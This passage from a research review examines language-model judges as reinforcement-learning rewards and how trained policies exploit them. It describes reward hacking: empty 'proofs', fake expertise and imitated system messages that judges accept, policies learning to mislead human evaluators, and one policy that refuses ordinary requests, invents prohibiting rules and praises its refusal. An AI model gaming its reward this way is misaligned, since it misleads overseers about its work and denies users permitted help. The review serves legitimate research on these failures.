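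Developers also have little way to test a prediction of what someone would conclude after long reflection. Predictions of how ordinary people change their minds are easier to test, and language models have done poorly at them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people in the United Kingdom who gave their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. None of the models reproduced the initial views of individual people. They chose neutral positions too often, changed their answers more often but by smaller amounts than people did, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. Experts with a long published record may be easier to predict than a "reflective person", who has no such record.

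The strongest reply is that predicting people can require knowing more than they do. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper involves predicting how an experiment turned out, which the researchers who ran it may not have been able to foresee. To predict which mistake someone will make in a calculation, it helps to know the right answer. A predictor can also reach a correct conclusion by writing out the steps a careful person would take, for the same reason that those steps work for the person. A judge that writes a critique before its verdict works this way, so its verdict may rest on a real check.

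This is a good answer to the view that a predictor can be no wiser than the people it predicts, but it leaves open whether the judge's information affects its verdict. If a base model has computed that a claim is false, but people would still endorse it, the next-token loss favours predicting an endorsement.

### Information that does not reach the verdict

Researchers can test part of this by comparing a judge's verdicts with its internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did so with 50 openly released models prompted to choose the better of two answers. One test used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better. Even when averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then fitted a probe, a small classifier, to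 each judge's activations without changing the judge, and the probes agreed with the labels 84.6 per cent of the time on average.

Part of this gap comes from length, since simply choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9 per cent of the time on this benchmark. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent, still well above the 50.7 per cent they reached with shuffled labels. The advantage also varied greatly between benchmarks:

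| Benchmark | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| JudgeBench | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The probes helped most where surface features were strongly related to the human labels. They added almost nothing on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. They also gave no advantage on two other tasks, where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. That format is the closest to an ordinary verdict reward, so the large gap on LLMBar may be weak evidence about judges that never compare answers.

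The probes also learned from human preferences. They show that some judges contain information that predicts people's choices better than the judges' verdicts do. A perfect human simulator would contain this information too, so the probes do not show that a judge represents what is true. Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that the probes also do not show that a judge uses the information when it forms its verdict. When they edited the activations of 41 judges, the edits could change the verdict starting about 58 per cent of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable only at about 91 per cent.

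*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies a small group of components in the middle and later layers that carries out much of the evaluation. It attributes unreliable judgements partly to how the result passes from these components to the output token. This fits the robot-video experiments described earlier, in which adding a chat template made the reward much less useful without changing the question. A model might therefore output a bad verdict even when its internal evaluation was sound.

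A judge's written reasons can also omit what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added irrelevant cues, such as where an answer came from, to comparisons. The judges, tuned models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. The changes were larger for creative writing than for factual explanations. Developers therefore can't reliably tell from a judge's written reasons whether it assessed the substance of an answer.

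These experiments show that verdicts can leave out information. They do not show a judge computing an uncomfortable truth but outputting the popular view, because the probes were scored against human preferences. Even information that the verdict includes may not affect the policy. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that very little of a judge's information about single answers carries over to new questions. A later section discusses this result.

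### False beliefs in human text

A more direct test uses questions that have a known answer and a popular wrong one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 such questions for *TruthfulQA*, on subjects such as health, law and politics. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and several other models, most of them base models. The best model answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This would be expected if the models were learning misconceptions from human text, since a better predictor also predicts the misconceptions better.

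The pattern has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the most capable models now often score highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. But Claude is an assistant that its developers trained to give accurate answers. The reversal shows that people can build large models that avoid these misconceptions, though larger base models may still predict them.

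Multiple-choice scores also need careful interpretation. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examines the current version of the benchmark, which pairs one true answer with one false answer and on which recent models approach the human score. A simple classifier trained on six features of an answer's wording, including its length and number of negations, separated true answers from false ones with 68.9 per cent accuracy without seeing the question. Negation is a useful clue because true answers to questions about misconceptions often say that something does not happen.

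The researchers then removed the pairs that contributed most to this pattern, keeping 476 of 790. They trained classifiers on small language models' internal representations, using all the pairs for one set of classifiers and the cleaned set for another. To separate truth from wording, they had a large language model write 131 new questions in which the false answer had the style of a typical true one, and checked the answers. On these questions, the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7 per cent of the time after training on all the pairs, and 45.0 per cent after training on the cleaned set. Only one of the other eight classifiers improved more, and a few hardly changed.

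On another 131 questions, which the language model answered in a natural style, the two Llama classifiers scored 63.4 and 61.1 per cent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that the first one relied so heavily on style. The human simulator poses the same difficulty, because reporting what is true and reporting what people would say can give the same answers on all the usual data. A developer discovers which rule a model has learned only when the two disagree. In reinforcement learning, the policy's search for reward can produce such cases.

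### Whose opinions and values?

A disputed question of value, unlike a misconception, has no agreed correct answer to compare with, and "what people would say" about it depends on which people are meant. For a base model, they are the people who write the kind of document that the prompt resembles. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population approves of something, but those who disapprove write about it four times as often. Approval then appears in only 0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.4), or 27 per cent, of the text, so an accurate predictor of that text would report disapproval, the minority view, as the likely verdict.

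Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' opinions with those of American survey respondents in 2023. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, extended their method to seven open reward models that developers had trained on preference data. For each survey question, Yang scored every possible answer with the reward model and converted the scores into a distribution that adds up to 1. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the agreement with a group of people is:

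agreement = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The distance is the average number of places along the scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a reward model gives four ordered answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the group's probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 1 and the agreement is 0.67.

The level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. On a set of conversations with people from many countries, agreement with all the respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the reward models tended to rank groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings of 60 groups in the American survey data. The models agreed most with people from the South who had less formal education. Yang also tried to steer the rewards towards particular groups by describing them in the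 prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame the biases. This suggests that a developer can't get a different person's verdict simply by asking for it, although an instructed judge may respond better to such a prompt than a reward model that outputs a score.

Some of these preferences probably come from the predictor underlying the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word or word piece in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and had trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

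The difference was systematic. The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half asking for something like the greatest thing ever and half for something like the worst. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. When it asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten top-scoring replies included five about relationships and none about achievement, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

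Christian and colleagues found the same split in the next-token probabilities of the tuned Gemma and Llama models, and in those of the base models before any tuning. To compare the two families more closely, they used the relation between rewards and policies from the previous section in reverse. Any two models define a reward that would turn one into the other, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Because this ratio can be enormous for words that neither model would ever write, they weighted it by the average probability:

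score = ½ × (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here, p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.63. A word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores only 0.0000035, although that is a thousandfold increase. By this measure, "Freedom" most distinguished the small Llama model from the small Gemma model, and "Love" was near the opposite end of the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

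The researchers also trained their own reward models from small tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preferences and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training, then leveled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that much training. A large gap also remained after more than 630,000 comparisons between two reward models from another group, which were trained in a way that preserves more of the original predictor.

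One-word replies are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on the reward for a page of legal advice. But the experiments show that two developers can use the same preference data and still get reward models that favor different values, because they started from different predictors. A developer who only prompts a model to judge replies has no preference data of their own to reduce this difference, so the choice of model may affect the reward even more.

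## How do trained models exploit a language-model judge?

A judge's mistakes and preferences affect a trained model only if the model produces answers the judge gets wrong. Reinforcement learning makes this likely, because its updates make overrated answers more common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the extent of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later experiments with language-model judges build on their method.

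### How true quality rises and then falls

To see what a reward misses, researchers need a trusted score to compare it with. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. All of these were GPT-3 models with an added scoring output, rather than language models instructed to act as judges. The team then optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which served as the gold label.

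The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, this formula fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (c − k × ln d)

The constant c describes how quickly quality improves at first, and k how strongly further optimisation works against that improvement. The curve peaks at d = e^(c/k − 1). With the invented values c = 1 and k = 0.4, it peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, where the gold score is 1.8. By d = 12.2, a divergence of about 148, the gain is gone. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

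Larger reward models had a smaller k, so the policy could improve for longer before quality declined. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, which a developer could also achieve by ending training sooner.

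Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model may score length highly, and the policy may then write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Under simple assumptions, random noise in the reward would slow the improvement but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were not capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that the curves might not hold for policies that were.

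### A judge that accepts wrong sums

In those experiments, the policy improved before it got worse, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found no clear improvement at any stage with a prompted judge. The policies were base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang first trained briefly on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The judges were tuned chat models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They were reference-free, meaning that they saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. Each judge had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the policy's final answer was correct.

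The reward was the calibrated verdict reward described earlier, based on the "Yes" and "No" logits. Wang used GRPO with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. The known answers to the problems provided the gold label, which stayed hidden from training. The table shows some of the results on 200 new problems, averaged over repeated runs:

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 | Correct answers, start → step 150 |
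|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

When trained against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy did not exceed its starting average accuracy at any evaluation, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent. Across all 12 pairs of policy and judge, the largest average gain in accuracy was 0.037, about one standard error.

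A lack of improvement could also mean that the training was too short or too weak to teach any mathematics. Wang therefore repeated the training with the gold label as the reward and tested the resulting models on 500 problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95 per cent interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the same training could improve this policy when the reward was correct. The smaller policy showed no clear gain, with a rise of 0.022 (interval −0.015 to 0.059), so its lack of improvement under a judge's reward may have had little to do with the judge. The falls in accuracy under the weakest judges are still notable, because nothing similar happened under the gold label.

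The training logs would have looked more encouraging to a developer. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the smaller policy's sampled training answers rose from 0.24 to 0.39 before it fell again. Wang tested the models from step 50 on new problems. With random sampling, accuracy was 0.13 higher than before training, but when the policy always chose its most likely next token, it was only 0.004 higher. Training had concentrated the policy on answers it was already likely to give, which made its random samples more accurate without improving its best guess. The same thing happened early in training with the gold label, so this rise does not indicate exploitation either.

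#### What the judge accepted

One of the accepted answers came from the larger policy at step 57, under the 7-billion-parameter judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The policy correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and wrote 31 instead of 41. The judge gave this answer a reward of 0.82.

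This was typical. An AI agent sorted 220 answers that the judges had accepted but that were wrong according to the gold label. The first error was a faulty plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation) in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The policies had not found strange strings of tokens that caused the judge to err, and they were not padding their answers. In nearly every pair, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

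#### Better judges and the limits of 12 pairs

To compare judges, Wang set a threshold for each pair at which the judge accepted 80 per cent of the starting policy's correct answers. The false-positive rate is then the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and the depth of exploitation is how much of the possible increase in that rate occurred:

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

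With the smaller policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose from about 0.27 to 0.86. That is a rise of 0.59 out of a possible 0.73, or a depth of 0.81. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, a depth of 0.37. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training generally accepted fewer of the policy's new mistakes (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairs, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge did better. Size was a poor guide across families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

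Wang could not determine statistically whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy. The experiment had only 12 pairs, with two to four runs of each, and many judges and policies appeared in more than one pair. Two of the pairs are evidence against the gap as the explanation for how fast exploitation happens. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, yet the small policy reached a depth of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner.

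The experiment also covered a narrow range of conditions. The judges answered in a single token, without writing a critique, and all the problems were of one type. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge much less capable than the policy, which is a common worry about supervising advanced models.

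### Which flaw does a policy find first?

Some judges accept text that does not even attempt an answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this in tuned models whose task was easier than that of Wang's judges, because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Fixed-rule checks missed about 14 per cent of correct answers, mostly because of formatting. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected, the trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent.

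The researchers then trained the checking model specifically for this task. On the difficult cases, it recognised 62 per cent of correct answers, up from 49 per cent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But during reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the trained checker, though it had not exploited the original. In further tests, checkers that wrote out their reasoning often accepted empty symbols or gibberish, while specialised checkers that gave only a verdict were much more resistant. Leaving out the reasoning is not enough to protect a judge, however, since Wang's judges also answered without it and accepted a great many wrong solutions.

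Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for why an accurate checker can be easier to exploit. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so the number of times this happens per training step should predict which flaw the policy exploits first. They call this number the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × policy's rate of producing the pattern × judge's rate of accepting it

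Their policy was a tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each step used 256 answers. They tested seven judges, all of which saw the correct answer. These are the measurements for two runs with the same judge, made before training:

| Run | Pattern | Policy's rate | Judge's rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unsupported claim of expertise | 0.0213 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| First | Empty "proof" that the answer is correct | 0.0059 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
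| Second | Empty "proof" that the answer is correct | 0.0140 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| Second | Imitation of a system message | 0.0187 | 0.30 | 1.4 |

In the first run, the policy exploited the claim of expertise, which it produced more than three times as often as the empty proof. Someone who tested only the judge would have predicted the empty proof, because the judge accepted it 90 per cent of the time. In the second run, the policy exploited the empty proof, though someone who looked only at the policy's habits would have predicted the imitation system message.

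The main experiment had 36 runs, and the researchers tracked 14 patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind made up at least 5 percentage points more of the policy's output than at the start, at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified it in 6 runs and the policy's rate alone in 2. Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well:

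ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

For an exposure of 3.33, the formula gives step 82. Exploitation in that run began at step 60, within the range of 44 to 153 that the researchers had recorded in advance.

Exposure explains the result that puzzled Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two checkers and found that the specially trained one accepted two trivial patterns on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original. On difficult problems, the policy exploited the trained checker in all three runs and the original in one. Yet the trained checker was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933). Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers gives little warning of the flaw, because they almost never contain these patterns. Newer and larger judges can have the same kind of flaw. A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters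 rejected nearly all of the patterns but accepted one trivial string on 85 per cent of problems.

#### Why only difficult problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained models on a difficult set of problems, which the starting policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved in five to seven. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on the difficult set, even though some patterns also had high exposure on the easy set.

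The reason they propose is GRPO's comparison of answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets this advantage:

advantage = √(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

On a difficult problem, honest attempts mostly fail, and an exploit may be the only answer that earns a reward. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is 2.5. If it accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to difficult problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted for roughly 2.6 times as much on the difficult set. The two sets came from somewhat different sources, but the gap in acceptance remained among problems from a single source.

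This finding is a problem for developers who want to use judges where no reliable checks exist. Training is most useful on problems that the policy usually fails, which are also the problems where a single false acceptance has the greatest effect.

#### The policies had help

Lyu and colleagues seeded the patterns into the policy before reinforcement learning, because the original policy produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for a short training run to strengthen them. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which contained a pattern, with each pattern appearing in 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. Three control runs without the seeded patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

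The controls do not show that an unseeded policy would be safe in a longer run. If a judge accepted all of those rare answers, their combined exposure would be 256 × 19 / 174,760, or about 0.03. The timing formula would then predict the first exploitation at around step 11,000, though this is far beyond the data behind the formula. The experiment explains which known flaw a policy exploits once it sometimes produces the pattern, but not how often such patterns arise naturally. Six more runs were somewhat more realistic, with only two patterns and 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples altered. Exposure identified the first pattern exploited in all six, including the two in the table.

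Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens next. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, it no longer scores above the group's average, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace it. This happened in three of the six runs with two patterns.

In four runs, the researchers also used a rule to block a single pattern. When they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, it exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 to 20 steps. The policy exploited the same pattern as before if the rule blocked some other pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs. It failed in the fourth because the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, barely more than the 26 per cent for the policy's answers in general, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

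### Surface exploits and convincing errors

The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment are surface exploits, meaning text that wins approval without attempting the task. The wrong sum in Wang's experiment is a convincing error, meaning a real attempt with a mistake that the judge misses. The two need different remedies. Anyone can recognise a surface exploit at a glance, and simple rules can often find it automatically. On 150 of the policies' answers, Lyu and colleagues' rules matched every label given by people who had not seen the rules' results. A filter for odd text would miss the error in the solution about Randy's pictures. Catching that error requires redoing the addition, and catching a faulty plan requires solving the problem.

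No person would accept a lone punctuation mark as the answer to a mathematics problem, so a judge that does predicts human judgement badly, and a better predictor would fix the fault. But a hurried reader might well accept Wang's wrong solutions, so a judge could predict that reader perfectly and still reward convincing errors, just as the human simulator rewards a good picture of a diamond.

Training on human feedback can also produce convincing errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Models rewarded only for correct answers and working programs did this less. With this reward, evaluators became more confident about the programs and better at judging them. In question answering, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the model wasn't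 rewarded for improving them, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

Wrong answers that fool a good judge seem more likely to fool other judges too. Wang showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge some of the wrong answers that policies had developed against Qwen judges. Those developed against the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled it, but those developed against the 1.5-billion-parameter one hardly did. A weak judge may have blind spots that other judges don't share, whereas a mistake that gets past a stronger judge is more likely to be hard to notice in general.

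A judge can also get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training proceeds, even though its parameters never change. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, without debate, a judge's verdicts became steadily less informative as the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Other researchers have seen similar results when a model trains on its own verdicts. Yue and Vance found that a judge's wrong rejections can also teach a model to refuse a whole category of questions, as the next section explains.

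#### Partial credit from a rubric

Many errors on open-ended questions fall between these two types. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. To check the judge, the researchers gave the same answers and rubrics to three of the most capable models then available, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They looked at criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit since the previous evaluation, and counted those that all three checking models rejected:

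| Judge used in training | Subject | New credits that all three models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39 per cent, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63 per cent, rising to 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15 to 21 per cent, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19 to 28 per cent, no upward trend |

Under the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent progress late in training was not real. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, the score was still improving when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in the same way as the small policy.

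The judge wrongly credited answers in three main ways. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, such as by giving a drug's dose but not the maximum duration of treatment. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related but different point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in almost the same proportions. Training made the existing kinds of error more frequent but did not lead to new ones.

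A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. When the three checking models used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge to the original on 86 per cent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

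Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. As training continued, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness as typical exploits of rubric rewards, and plants known biases in judges to study how those biases lead to exploitation.

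### When the gold standard is fooled as well

Wang and Lyu could check answers against known solutions. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so researchers usually treat a more capable model's verdict as the gold label. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores and to serve as judges. Plain judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. The policies were tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,200 steps with the judge's expected score as the reward.

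The table compares how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before they were used in training, where 100 is perfect agreement, with how gpt-oss-120b later scored the policies:

| Judge | Agreement | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 14 billion | 87.8 | Scores fell as the judge's own scores rose |
| Plain, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Scores fell as the judge's own scores rose |
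| Reasoning, 8 billion, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Scores fell as the judge's own scores rose |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained to copy that reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained to copy that reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |

Plain judges of every size led to the pattern Gao and colleagues had described. Larger ones delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent it. The researchers tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the largest plain judge, and none stopped the exploitation. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b predicted the outcome poorly, since the judge in the table that agreed with it least was one of the two that seemed to work.

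The success of the reasoning judges was misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that each one refused an ordinary request, invented a rule prohibiting it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. For example, when the prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words about personal habits, the policy wrote no essay. In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as genuine and gave the answer a 9.

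The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included a warning about answers designed to get a high score and a direction to mark them as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but failed to stop it. The trick also worked on a different judge in a different format, GPT-4.1 comparing pairs of answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2, but 39.1 per cent on the difficult technical prompts.

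An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8 and 86.2 per cent on the two parts of Arena-Hard, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Among other tricks, the policy added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the competing answer for not meeting them. The results do not show how easily a policy could fool a current judge, because more capable judges now exist and policies that started from Qwen models did not reach the same scores.

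The reasoning judges that led to high scores had all learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They probably also copied its weaknesses, so exploits that worked on them worked on the larger gpt-oss-120b too. The plain judges had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b did not share, which is why its scores exposed the exploitation. If so, training can look successful because the judge closely resembles the model used to check it and both are wrong about the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own study, the three checking models may also share faults with the judges they checked.

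The exploit also took a long time to appear. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, which suggests that the policies found an effective strategy only after long exploration. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and those of Lyu and colleagues lasted 300, so they could have missed a similar exploit. This was a surface exploit by the definition above, because anyone who read the answer could see that the essay was missing.

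## What does the trained model take over from its judge, and when does the reward drift?

Two judges with the same error rate affect the trained model differently if one misjudges scattered answers and the other underrates answers on a whole topic. Yue and Vance separated these effects in 814 training runs by testing the trained models on questions absent from training.

Their policies were two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each had to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Training used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a fairly strong KL penalty (weight 0.2), and the tests used about 750 other questions.

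The rewards came from an answer key and from five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, prompted to reply "Yes" or "No". Other graders included the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a judge that saw the correct answer.

At the usual threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "Yes", the reference-free judge built on Qwen accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Policies trained on these verdicts learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50 or 35 per cent of the answers. At the 35 per cent setting, the Qwen judge's threshold was about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.96.

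### What the judge knows about single answers

When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. The clearest evidence came from an artificial grader that accepted 35 per cent of all possible wrong answers, chosen by a scrambling formula that no policy could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 per cent of their wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

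The trained models hardly picked up the judge's correct knowledge either. Yue and Vance compared them with a rule that needs no training. The rule samples 32 answers from the original model and abstains on the questions where the fewest samples agree. It abstained as often as the trained model did, and both were scored from 0 to 100 using the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Score compared with the rule | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 questions | Right answers made wrong, per 100 questions |
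|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Judge shown the correct answer | +1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Original model's own majority answer | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The last grader had no outside knowledge, so its row shows how much training alone changes the answers. After accounting for that change, the other three graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

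A reward can only select among answers that the policy already gives. After training, the policy has no grader for new questions and must rely on its own confidence. Training taught it to use that confidence in one attempt instead of 32, which saves computation, but even training with an answer key did not make it much better at recognising its own mistakes.

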